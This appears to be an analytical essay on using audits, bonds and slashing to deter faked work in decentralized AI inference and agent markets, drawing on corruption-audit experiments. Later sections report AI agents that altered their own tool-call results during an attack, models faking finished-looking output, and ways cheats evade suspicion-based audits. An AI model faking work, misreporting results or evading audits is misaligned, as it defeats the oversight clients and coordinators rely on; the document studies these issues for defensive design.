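Cheats will use free appeals as readily as honest workers, but a deposit that is lost if the appeal fails can deter them. An honest worker who appeals has a 70% chance of recovering its $60, while a cheat has a 30% chance. Appealing is therefore worthwhile for a cheat only if the deposit is below $26, and for an honest worker only if it is below $140. With a $30 deposit, only honest workers appeal, and the audit rate needed falls from 12.5% to 8.8%. The honest worker's average loss rises slightly, to 72 cents, because it sometimes loses the deposit as well, and an honest worker who can't raise $30 can't appeal.

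A judge can also abstain when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the same judge condemns only the cases that look clearest, which include 50% of fakes and 5% of honest work. The required audit rate falls to 11.1% and the honest worker's loss to 33 cents. But workers will learn what makes a judge abstain. If cheats can make half of those clear fakes look ambiguous, the detection rate drops to 25% and the audit rate must rise to 25%. The coordinator can limit this by sending unclear cases to a slower, more careful judge instead of automatically paying the worker.

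### Cheating disguised as a malfunction

Some wrong results are accidental. While testing *EigenAI*, its developers found that faulty memory chips were changing outputs, and they now require error-correcting memory. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the model from choosing the most likely words. It sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An auditor comparing outputs would have flagged these results just as they would a deliberate substitution.

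Slashing a worker for a broken chip seems unfair, but a cheat can claim to have one. Suppose a worker can keep its $50 bond by persuading the coordinator that a fault was accidental. If this excuse works for cheats half the time, their average loss when caught falls from $60 to $35, and the audit rate needed to deter them rises from 5.6% to 9.5%. If it always works, the rate rises to 33.3%, and audits cost $1.33 per claim instead of 22 cents. If cheats can also redo the job and collect their pay, audits no longer deter them.

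The alternative is to penalize every wrong result, whatever the cause. If 1% of honest labelling jobs go wrong by accident and audits catch 90% of those they check, the penalties cost honest workers about 3 cents per job, far less than the extra audits would cost. They also give workers a reason to test their equipment. This rule is therefore better when accidents are rare and independent of one another.

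A persistent fault is more serious. If a worker doing 20 jobs a day ran the wrong model version for two weeks without noticing, audits at the break-even rate would catch it about 14 times and cost it $840, half of what it would have earned from honest work. The coordinator can reduce this loss by reporting each failed audit immediately, so the worker can stop and fix the fault, or by taking only part of the bond for a first failure.

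The coordinator could also let workers withdraw a claim without penalty before the audit draw. An honest worker who discovers a fault would then lose only the pay for the affected jobs. A cheat would gain nothing from withdrawing, because it would give up the $10 it was trying to collect. After the draw, the coordinator should no longer allow penalty-free withdrawals, since a cheat would withdraw only the claims selected for an audit.

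## Does the deterrent last over many tasks, new identities and collusion?

Taking only part of the bond for a first failure is kinder to a worker with a broken chip, but it weakens the deterrent for a worker with many jobs ahead. Suppose the labelling worker is paid on delivery and posts one standing bond of $600 for all its jobs. Each fake exposed by an audit costs it 10% of the remaining bond. The first detection costs $60, so a 5% chance of exposure is just enough to deter the first fake. But the second detection costs $54 and the tenth only $23, while the worker still gains $3 from every fake. After 200 fakes, it has gained $600 and lost about $380 on average, leaving it $220 better off than an honest worker.

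*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses this problem for services that use restaking, in which people who have locked up money on Ethereum also pledge it as a bond for other services. Let S be the initial bond, α the share of the remaining bond lost at each detection, and δ (the discount factor) roughly the probability that the worker is still in the market in the next round. The paper assumes that audits make no mistakes.

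A worker that always cheats gains g in every round, and its bond shrinks to S(1 − pα)^t on average after t rounds. Weighting round t by δ^t and adding up all the rounds gives

total gain = g/(1 − δ)

total penalty = pαS/(1 − δ + δpα)

The penalty is at least as large as the gain when

pαS ≥ g × (1 + δpα/(1 − δ))

To deter a single fake, pαS only has to reach g. In the paper's worked example, p is 1%, α is 20% and δ is 0.95, so the multiplier in brackets is 1.038 and the bond has to be 3.8% larger.

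Dividing both sides by pα makes the condition easier to interpret:

S ≥ g/(pα) + g × δ/(1 − δ)

The first term is the bond that deters one fake, and the second is what the worker would gain by cheating in every later round it expects to stay for. The labelling worker therefore needs a bond of $600 plus $3 for each further job it expects to do, or $900 for 100 further jobs and $3,600 for 1,000.

### How large is the gap?

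Shang and colleagues estimate that cheating could raise a provider's income by 5.4–8.2% at *EigenAI*, 2.6–3.9% at *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for decentralized inference, and 1.5–2.5% at Sertn, a similar service. These figures come from a model with several doubtful assumptions, not from observed cheating.

Shang and colleagues use a discount factor (δ) of 0.92 to 0.98, which is too low for their own data. They treat each day as a round and estimate that 0.5–1.5% of operators leave per day. Adding the small cost of locking up money gives a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995. Their lower range would require 2–8% of operators to leave every day. The table shows the effect of this difference with a 1% audit rate and a 20% slash.

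| Discount factor | Expected stay | Extra bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 12 days | 2% |
| 0.95 | 20 days | 4% |
| 0.98 | 50 days | 10% |
| 0.985 | 67 days | 13% |
| 0.995 | 200 days | 40% |

The longer stays also match the paper's remark that operators typically remain for several months, so the gap in the required bond is larger than in the 1.038 example.

However, the paper's profit estimates don't match its formula. For Sertn, the formula gives a gain of 0.14–0.24% at the stated δ of 0.95, about a tenth of the published estimate. At a δ of 0.995 it gives 1.4–2.3%, so the published estimate would be roughly right for operators who stay much longer.

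All these estimates also assume a bond only just large enough to deter a single fake. If cheating saves a quarter of the price, the stricter condition requires a bond of 130 times the reward for a query when δ is 0.95, and 175 times when δ is 0.995. Shang and colleagues put actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward, which is already large enough by their own condition.

That conclusion depends on treating a whole day's work as one job. A provider may answer between 10,000 and a million queries before it leaves, and each one is a new chance to save money. If each query counts as a round, a provider that expects to answer 100,000 more needs a bond of about 25,000 times the reward, above the top of the range. The 1% audit rate used for EigenAI is also uncertain, because its random light audits can't lead to slashing. A designer should calculate the gap from the number of jobs that one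 shrinking bond covers.

### Taking or refilling the whole bond

The gap disappears if a worker loses its whole bond and is removed the first time it is caught. No later, smaller penalties follow, and the worker also loses its future honest income. In the simulations by Shang and colleagues, cheats under this rule ended up 84–87% worse off than honest workers. In the labelling example, taking all of a $60 standing bond would deter the first fake as much as taking a $600 bond a tenth at a time, and it would deter later fakes more.

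Shang and colleagues explain that operators avoid full confiscation because re-running a model can produce false disagreements, and because a fault that affects many workers at once would remove them all. The first reason is weaker for EigenAI, whose outputs match byte for byte on the same type of chip. Confiscating the whole bond also needn't cost honest workers more on average, since the designer can make the bond smaller. Expulsion costs them more. A labelling worker that earns $120 a day and is wrongly shut out for a month loses $3,600.

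A simpler solution is to make the worker refill its bond. In Qazi's model, a slashed provider can't work again until it has restored the full amount, so each detection costs it as much as the one before. The separate $50 bond on each labelling job has the same effect. Shang and colleagues don't compare their remedy with this rule. The refill rule's main weakness is that an honest worker without spare money may be unable to return after a false flag. Qazi's model leaves this problem out by assuming that providers can always refill at once.

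### Audits and penalties that depend on history

Shang and colleagues propose three changes to make repeated cheating riskier. Each worker gets a suspicion score based on unusual outputs, changes in response times or prompt lengths, and disagreement with other providers. With their suggested settings, the audit rate starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point for each point of suspicion on a 100-point scale. They assume a worker who fakes everything would produce suspicion readings of 45. The score adjusts slowly, so this worker's audit rate would reach only about 12% after 35 days and eventually 23.5%.

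The share of the bond lost at each detection also depends on the worker's record. A newcomer loses 21.5% the first time and 50% of the remainder each time after that. The second detection therefore takes 39% of the original bond and the third takes 20%, so penalties still shrink, but only after most of the bond is gone. The formula treats a failed audit as proof of dishonesty that no number of clean audits can undo, so an honest worker would face the 50% rate permanently after one false flag.

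Finally, a worker who asks to withdraw its bond has to wait while the amount at risk falls steadily to zero over 200 rounds, or 200 days. Some delay is necessary because a labelling worker allowed to withdraw immediately could fake its last day's 20 jobs and remove the bond before the audits finished. A two-day delay would prevent this if the challenge window is two days and disputes freeze the bond. Locking up $600 for 200 days costs $33 in interest, or about half that if the coordinator releases it gradually.

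The table shows how much cheats out-earned honest workers in the paper's main simulation. The simple rules set a constant audit rate and take a fixed share of the remaining bond.

| Cheating strategy | Simple rule, 50% slash | Simple rule, 40% slash | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable constant rate | 9.4% | 13.6% | 6.2% |
| Cheat, then leave | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| Fake half the jobs | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

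The abstract's figure of a 31–54% cut in profits compares the remedy with the weaker simple rule. Compared with the stronger one, the remedy cuts profits from the first two strategies by 34% and 21%, and makes no clear difference to the third. Cheating remains profitable in every row. Shang and colleagues deliberately weakened the remedy here by starting its penalties at 10% of the bond.

A second set of simulations used a higher starting penalty. At 20%, cheating at the best constant rate still earned 2.9% more than honest work. Cheating and then leaving lost 1.2%, but that result was too uncertain to rule out a small gain. At 30%, cheating at a constant rate earned nothing extra, and cheating and leaving lost 8.8%. The paper calls this the deployment regime, but the audit rate still started at 20%, compared with the 1% the paper gives for a service like EigenAI. The simulations therefore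 don't show how well the remedy would deter cheating at a 1% audit rate.

The paper's formulas suggest that at a 1% starting rate, the remedy would reduce the required bond by 7% if δ is 0.95 and by 43% if it is 0.995, so correcting the discount factor makes the remedy more attractive. But a fixed audit rate of 2.5% would give the same protection with the smaller bond, even at a δ of 0.995. The extra audits would cost 6 cents per claim on labelling jobs, which may be better than scoring every worker and delaying withdrawals for months.

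The remedy also depends on suspicion rising when workers cheat. Shang and colleagues tested this with nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models, mixing answers from a cheaper model into those of the promised one. The suspicion signal rose with the share of substituted answers in every pair, but the prompts came from templates, and nobody was trying to evade detection. A worker who matched the usual response times and outputs would be audited at little more than the starting rate.

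If a failed audit leads to lower pay, as in Qazi's model, one period of probation is enough, and adding more periods at the same low pay weakens deterrence. A worker with many periods of probation left gains little from passing its next audit, so it has less reason to work honestly.

### Starting again under a new name

A bad record matters only if the worker can't discard it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings in business. The agent can keep working honestly, or cheat once, take part of the value entrusted to it, and start again with a poor reputation or a new name. Reputation deters cheating only if rebuilding it costs more than the agent can gain by cheating. A good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because clients trust the agent with more valuable work.

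Suppose an established labelling worker gets 20 jobs a day, while a new name starts with five and takes 30 days to rise steadily to 20. Starting again under a new name would cost the worker about $1,350 in lost profit. If a failed audit always destroyed the worker's reputation, its loss from failing would rise from $60 to $1,410, and an audit rate of 0.24% would be enough to deter cheating. If rebuilding took only three days, restarting would cost $135 and the audit rate would have to be 1.7%. If clients treated the new name like the old one, the required rate would return to 5.6%.

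An operator can also fake a reputation through a Sybil attack, in which it poses as many operators. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another. It recommends linking every agent to a responsible person or organisation and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. But *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, finds that no current standard guarantees that two agents have different operators.

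Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tried to base ratings on payments instead. The 66 million agent transactions in their data total $6.1 million, or about 9 cents each, so a long history is cheap to buy. They therefore rate a provider through chains of payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost 20% of what the buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard rating based on similar customers. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, limit the damage directly. Each payment uses up some of the trust that honest agents have extended, which bounds those agents' possible losses even if an attacker creates 10,000 identities.

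A market that can't rely on reputation has to give newcomers something else to lose. It could require them to post the $1,350 as a refundable bond, but this would exclude honest workers who don't have the money. Lin and Zhang's newcomer audits and withheld pay avoid this problem. They also deter cheating when new names are free, because a cheat who returns under a new name has no withheld earnings and faces the newcomer audits again.

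Frequent changes of name can still be expensive for the market. Under Lin and Zhang's schedule, 1,000 jobs require about 15 audits if done under one name, but about 520 if spread over 100 names. At $4 per audit, the cost rises from $61 to about $2,070. A registration fee of around $20 per name would cover the extra audits, though honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

Shang and colleagues propose treating every newcomer with enough suspicion that a caught worker gains nothing by re-registering. But the condition in their lemma is the reverse of the one in its proof. The lemma requires more suspicion when registration costs more, although a higher fee should reduce the suspicion needed.

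### Many names at once

An operator can also run many disposable identities in parallel. Javarone, Leonardos and Ventre (*NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms*, 2026) study programmes that pay a reward for each identity that submits a claim, such as proof of attending an event. The issuer pays after a delay of T periods and audits claims at random in the meantime. It also links identities that share devices, funding or behaviour, and if one is caught, the whole group forfeits its rewards.

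Let R be the reward, k the cost of creating an identity and submitting a false claim, and q the chance that a false claim stays eligible from one period to the next. Let F be the penalty on the group, a the audit rate per period and s the chance that an audit recognises a false claim. Farming rewards with any number of identities is unprofitable if

q^T × R ≤ k + T × F × −ln(1 − as)

The left side is the expected reward from one more identity. The right side is the cost of that identity plus the extra risk it brings to the group. Delay helps because some false claims lapse and auditors get more time to find the rest.

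In the paper's example, the reward is 100, a false identity costs 10 and the penalty is 50. Auditors recognise 60% of the false claims they check. In each period, 95% of genuine claims and 85% of false ones stay eligible. Without audits, payment must be delayed 14.2 periods to deter false claims, and genuine participants can then expect only 48% of their rewards. The best combination is a delay of about four periods and an audit rate of 30% per period, which raises that share to 81%. If the issuer then cuts the audit rate to 5%, an attacker profits most by using four or five identities. If it stops auditing, there is no limit to the number of identities an attacker can profitably use.

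The example assumes that cheats abandon their accounts sooner than honest users do. That is doubtful for AI agents, since software can keep an idle account eligible at almost no cost. If false claims never lapsed, a four-period delay would require an audit rate of 60% instead of 32%.

Linking identities could also reduce the number of audits needed for labelling. If an operator has 20 names with one open job each, and one detection forfeits everything, it would lose $1,200, so an audit rate of 0.28% would deter a $3 fake. If the coordinator can't link the names, the required rate goes back to 5.6%. Javarone and colleagues expect partial linking to weaken the deterrent, but they don't calculate by how much. Mistaken links could also punish honest agents. An honest agent that uses the same cloud provider as a cheating one might be taken for the same operator and lose its bond.

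### When auditors work with the cheat

Collusion with auditors lowers the detection rate, d. Suppose a fifth of auditors would approve this worker's fakes, and the system picks one auditor at random. Then d falls from 90% to 72%, so the audit rate has to rise from 5.6% to 6.9%, which raises the cost from 22 to 28 cents per claim. If the worker knows in advance which auditor it will get, it can fake only the jobs that go to colluding auditors, and d is zero for those jobs. So the system should choose the auditor after the worker has submitted.

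Lin and Zhang leave collusion as an open problem but suggest using several independent auditors. If any one of three auditors can open a dispute, collusion works only when all three are the worker's friends, which would happen 0.8% of the time. But three re-runs cost $12, which raises the cost to 67 cents per claim. When a fixed share of auditors is corrupt and auditors are drawn at random, auditing more claims with one auditor each is always cheaper than assigning more auditors to each claim.

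Several auditors are more useful against bribes offered after the draw. A worker facing exposure would pay up to $60 for a clean verdict, and an auditor who could earn $25 by exposing the fake might accept $40. If three auditors could each claim the $25, the worker would have to pay more than $75 in total, which is more than the clean verdict is worth.

The coordinator can also audit the auditors. Suppose it re-checks 10% of clean verdicts at random, and the second check catches 90% of fakes. To make a $60 bribe unprofitable, an auditor must then have at least $667 at stake on each verdict. The re-checks add about 2 cents per labelling claim, plus interest on the auditors' bonds. Planted errors are a poor substitute, because a bribed auditor can report them all and approve only its partner's fakes.

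Colluding judges can also raise f. Because EigenAI needs two thirds of a committee to confirm a disputed result, a group with slightly more than a third of the votes can have an honest worker slashed. The paper assumes that at least two thirds of the stake is honest. Even then, a small committee can by chance include too many colluders. If 20% of potential judges collude, a random committee of nine would clear a fake 0.3% of the time but condemn honest work 9% of the time. EigenAI reduces this risk by using committees that hold most of the stake, which requires more re-runs.

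VeriLLM lets a single honest verifier overrule a colluding group by submitting a zero-knowledge proof of the error. These proofs take a lot of computation, but the system needs one only in a dispute. The protection fails if no honest verifier is available.

### Tampering with the draw

Manipulating which claims are audited lowers p. If an insider warns the worker about half of its audits before it submits its work, the effective audit rate falls from 5.6% to 2.8% and cheating becomes profitable. Selecting audits with public randomness that appears only after submission restores the full rate. Waiting an hour for that randomness adds less than a tenth of a cent in interest on the labelling worker's $60.

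A worker with enough false names could also be drawn to audit itself. EigenAI guards against this by weighting its choice of judges by stake, so splitting the same money among 100 names doesn't improve the worker's chances. A wealthy operator can still improve its chances by staking more, so the coordinator should also exclude any auditor it can link to the worker.

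## What is the evidence that audits deter, and does it apply to AI agents?

The audit rates calculated so far assume that a worker weighs the gain from faking work against the expected loss. Economists have tested this assumption on village officials, mayors and taxpayers, who risked fines, prosecution or their reputations rather than a bond. The threat of an audit reduced cheating, but a good deal of cheating continued even when an audit was certain.

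### Raising the chance of an audit

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a government grant of about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. Olken picked 283 of the villages at random and, once their budgets were fixed but before they bought any materials, told them that the agency would definitely audit them.

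To measure theft, Olken compared what each village claimed to have spent on its road with an estimate of what the road actually cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals any, so the team built four short test roads to measure how much material normally disappears.

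| Spending | Missing without the announcement | Missing with the announcement | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 27.7% | 19.2% | 8.5 points |
| Main road and extras such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | 9.1 points |
| Materials for the road | 24.0% | 16.2% | 7.8 points |
| Unskilled labour on the road | 31.2% | 23.1% | 7.7 points |

The estimated effects adjust for other parts of the experiment, so they don't exactly match the differences between the columns. The effect on the main road is borderline statistically significant, and it falls to 4.8 points when Olken compares villages only with others in the same district and at the same stage of the grant programme. The effect with the extras included stays at around nine points however Olken calculates it.

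The threat of an audit seems to have caused this drop, since most of the audited villages saw no auditor until the engineers had measured their roads. Villages that also had an audit during construction did no better than the other audited villages. An audit of the labelling job has to work the same way, by changing what the worker does before anyone checks.

Going from a 4% chance of an audit to certainty is a much bigger change than most optimistic systems could afford. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) studied a smaller increase in Brazil. In May 2009, the federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*). This raised the audit risk for the 120 municipalities by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig estimate that the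 share of audited procurement money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption by about 15. They found no improvement in health services or in the targeting of cash benefits.

The Brazilian result relies on what auditors found, so it could partly reflect officials hiding corruption better. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this in their own study of the country's audits and found none. Neither experiment changed the official penalties, so both are evidence that the probability of an audit matters. They can't show whether an audit rate of 5.6% would deter a labelling worker, because that depends on how the worker's gain from cheating compares with its loss if caught.

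### Why a fifth of the money still went missing

Even when an audit is certain, a penalty may be unlikely. Auditors found some fault in 90% of the Indonesian villages they visited, but most of the faults were procedural. Half of the villages hadn't kept their daily spending ledger properly, 38% hadn't followed the rules for buying materials and 17% lacked receipts. In one case, auditors couldn't verify the purchase of 300 sacks of cement because there was no receipt, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft.

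The auditors did notice real differences between villages. Villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. But the auditors couldn't prove most of their suspicions, so in the deterrence inequality, p was 100% but d was low.

The penalty was also weak, since prosecutions of village officials were rare. The auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, so the main risks for a village head were embarrassment and losing the next election. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. This suggests that audits work better when more is at stake, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because elections were not randomly assigned.

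Officials may also have switched to something the auditors didn't check. In villages expecting an audit, more of the jobs on the road went to relatives of the people running the project. Olken thinks hiring relatives may have replaced some of the theft, though there are innocent explanations, such as relatives being more reliable workers. Similarly, an agent whose code faces an audit by test suite can do the tested parts properly and cut corners on documentation or security.

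Audits add little when a third party has already reported the facts. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. People evaded almost no tax on income that a third party, such as an employer, had reported to the authority, but they evaded a substantial amount on income that only they reported. The audits and letters affected only how people reported this second kind of income.

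An agent's own report of its computing hours is like self-reported income, while an invoice sent directly by the cloud company is like an employer's report. A client who can get the invoice can save its audits for the parts of the job that only the agent can describe. This agrees with Hua and colleagues' finding that better logs more than tripled the detection of broken rules in customer-service work.

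### Learning from past audits

Brazil's audit office has chosen municipalities by public lottery since 2003. By February 2015, it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so many had been audited more than once. Avis and colleagues found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those having their first audit. Both groups had faced the same chance of selection, so a higher audit rate can't explain the difference. The 8% also isn't the programme's total effect, because mayors who had never been audited knew about the lottery too.

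This is probably because mayors can't tell how many lotteries the government will hold in future, so they learn from experience. An audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media, where the mayor would probably have heard about it. In some laboratory experiments, by contrast, participants already knew the audit rate and cheated more just after an audit.

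Past audits also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. Avis and colleagues fitted a model to their data and attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences, and much less to their fear of losing elections. In simulations with the model, corruption would fall by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors if they thought an audit 10% more likely than before (in relative terms). Making the legal consequences 10% more severe would reduce corruption by 9.8%. The probability of an audit and the severity of the consequences therefore have roughly similar effects, as they would for a worker who cares only about average earnings. These simulated figures depend on the model's assumptions about how mayors think.

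Another of the simulations suggests that publishing an audit record may do little to deter cheating. Giving every municipality information about its neighbours' audits had only a modest effect, because it led some mayors to overestimate the chance of an audit and others to underestimate it. Avis and colleagues expect the effect to stay small unless mayors start with biased beliefs or don't follow Bayes' rule when they revise them. Publication should therefore help most in a market where workers mainly underestimate the audit rate, and a coordinator can find out whether they do by asking them.

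The audits did not reduce mismanagement, as distinct from corruption. We would expect this if the threat of a penalty deters only people who know they are doing something wrong.

### Asking the public to check

Olken also tested something close to an open challenge window. Villages already held public meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head decided whom to invite. In some randomly chosen villages, Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, it also handed out anonymous comment forms and had a summary of the replies read aloud at the meeting.

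Attendance rose by about 40%, and the forms produced hundreds of comments in each village, but the total amount of missing money did not measurably fall. The invitations did reduce missing wages. Olken suggests that villagers had a personal reason to check whether they had been paid, but could leave checking the gravel to others. Materials made up about three quarters of the spending, so the overall effect was small.

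Voluntary challengers have a similar problem, but a reward for exposing fraud gives them a motive that the villagers lacked. The Indonesian result therefore doesn't show that paid challenges would fail, though it does suggest that making it easy to complain is not enough.

The comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed out all of them. When the heads of hamlets and neighbourhoods helped distribute the forms, they could give them to the officials' supporters. An agent market would run a similar risk if it let the worker decide who could see the files needed for a challenge.

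### Cheating in AI services

Lin and Zhang cite *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 paper by Yage Zhang and colleagues, as evidence that some sellers in paid markets for model access make false claims about which model they provide. The paper covers "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Such resellers ordinarily post no bond and face no random audits, so the paper shows that some sellers cheat when there is little to stop them, but it doesn't measure how many would still cheat with $60 at stake on each job.

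The prices in Lin and Zhang's paper give some idea of how tempting it is to cheat. BeeNet, the live network they describe, pays the owner of a graphics card about 5.6 cents per million tokens. They assume a 350-watt card and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost of honest work then depends mainly on how many requests the card handles at once. The last column applies the same proportions to a $10 job with $60 at stake and a 90% detection rate, and assumes cheating saves all the electricity.

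| Card's output per second | Electricity per million tokens | Share of the owner's pay | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 7.8 cents | 139% | 25.8% |
| 400 tokens | 1.9 cents | 34% | 6.3% |
| 1,600 tokens | 0.5 cents | 9% | 1.7% |

An owner whose card handles one request at a time loses money by working honestly. Lin and Zhang's usual limit on the gain from cheating, the price of the job, holds only when honest work is profitable, so it doesn't apply here. An honest owner would leave, so those who stay are likely to have cheap electricity or to be cheating. Sending each card enough work to fill it would reduce the temptation to cheat more than a small increase in the audit rate would. But a strong temptation isn't proof of cheating, and these figures leave out the owner's other costs.

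The owner also has to value what the penalty takes away. BeeNet pays in internal credits, and Lin and Zhang say that the market still needs to measure how much owners value them. If a labelling worker thought $60 in credits was worth only $30, while faking still saved it $3 in real money, the audit rate needed to deter faking would double from 5.6% to 11.1%.

### Does the penalty reach the model?

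The operator of an AI agent is a person or a firm, so the evidence from mayors and village officials applies reasonably well. In some ways, a carefully calculated penalty should work better on operators than on these officials. A village builds a road once, but an operator may submit thousands of similar claims and can work out what cheating costs on average.

That experience also makes an operator more dangerous, because the operator can try several kinds of fake and learn which ones auditors miss. At the break-even audit rate, these trials cost the operator nothing on average, since each fake's $3 gain is offset by an expected $3 loss. At twice that rate, each trial costs $3 on average, which is a good reason to audit more than the minimum.

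The model that does the work may fake a result even when its operator would prefer honest work, because its training rewarded answers that looked finished. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no bond to lose, and investigators found that some of them had altered the results of their own tool calls. Slashing an operator's bond takes nothing from the model, so it affects later work only if the operator retrains the model, replaces it or supervises it more closely.

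The usual break-even rate may not give the operator enough reason to do any of these. Suppose a model fakes 5% of labelling jobs but uses as much computing on the fakes as on honest work, so the operator gains nothing from them. At an audit rate of 5.6%, each fake costs the operator $3 on average, or 15 cents per job across all its jobs. If a more reliable model would cost an extra $1 per job, the operator will keep the faulty one and pay the penalties. The system would have to audit 37% of claims or raise the loss to $400 to make the better model worthwhile. It can therefore be much cheaper to deter an operator from choosing to cheat than to make it prevent its model from cheating.

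Penalties can also change which models survive in a market, whether or not they influence any model's decisions. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of AI models that answer questions and rank one another's answers. Each model's reputation is a weighted average of its past reputation and its recent accuracy, and models with a poor reputation lose influence and income. Operators may also retrain their models on winning answers. Larin and colleagues expect this pressure to make the network more capable over time.

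But the pressure favours whatever the judges reward, which isn't always honesty. Suppose a model fakes 10% of labelling jobs, saving its operator $3 each time, and auditors check just enough jobs for the expected penalties to cancel the saving if they catch 90% of the fakes they check. If they catch only 30% at the same audit rate, the model earns its operator 20 cents more per job than an honest one. Operators who keep whichever model earns most would end up with models whose fakes are hard to detect, even if none of them had set out to cheat.

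A model might also respond directly to a penalty described in its instructions. Lin and Zhang prove their results for a rational worker and don't test whether a language model behaves like one. The simulations by Shang and colleagues don't test this either, because the simulated cheats followed fixed strategies.

An experiment could test whether audits deter AI agents by giving a model the same jobs under different announced audit rates and penalties, then checking every answer. Some of the settings should have the same expected loss, such as a 5% chance of losing $60 and a 20% chance of losing $15. A model that maximizes its average earnings should cheat equally often under both, and more often if the announced chance drops to 0.1% with the same penalty. If it behaves just as well at 0.1%, it is probably reacting to being told about an audit and not to the size of the risk. That effect could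 still be useful, but the deterrence inequality couldn't be used to predict how long it would last or whether it would survive retraining.

If a warning halved the rate of cheating from 10% to 5%, such an experiment would need about 430 independent jobs with the warning and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result would apply only to the model and the kind of work tested, so a market that switched to a new model would have to repeat the experiment.

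### What a clean record can show

Larin and colleagues say that optimistic machine learning has "proven effective in practice" because ORA, a service that runs AI models for smart contracts, has processed millions of inferences without a successful attack. They give no source for this. They promote a rival design, so they have no obvious motive to flatter ORA, but we would still need data on how many of the inferences anyone checked.

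A lack of known attacks, like a lack of disputes, may only mean that few people looked. The number of attacks also depends on how much an attacker could gain. Millions of answers worth a fraction of a cent each, without a known attack, would be weak evidence that a service whose answers controlled large payments would be safe.

Evidence from rollups needs the same caution. Arbitrum once let only approved parties take part in disputes, so a lack of incidents in that period is weak evidence of how the system would perform if anyone could submit and challenge claims.

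Lin and Zhang describe their own test of BeeNet more carefully. They sent it 32 requests in October 2026, and all returned an answer. In 16 of these, the model always chose its most likely next token, and the outputs were identical word for word within each of the two models tested. This is consistent with the idea that an auditor could check such work by re-running it. But even if all 16 were independent comparisons, the true mismatch rate between honest runs could be as high as 17%, while the market can tolerate false flags on at most 0.9% of audited honest jobs. It would take more than 330 honest runs without a mismatch to show that the rate is below that limit.

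All 32 requests also ran on machines labelled as having the same type of graphics card, so the test doesn't show how well re-running works across different owners' equipment. It also included no known fakes, which are needed to measure a detection rate. Lin and Zhang acknowledge these limits and add that they couldn't verify how the service works internally.

A service that has run millions of inferences could produce much stronger evidence at little cost by having an outside party re-run 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and publish every result. If the re-runs could reliably detect false outputs and found none, the rate of false outputs in the sampled period would very probably be below 0.1%, regardless of how many disputes there were.
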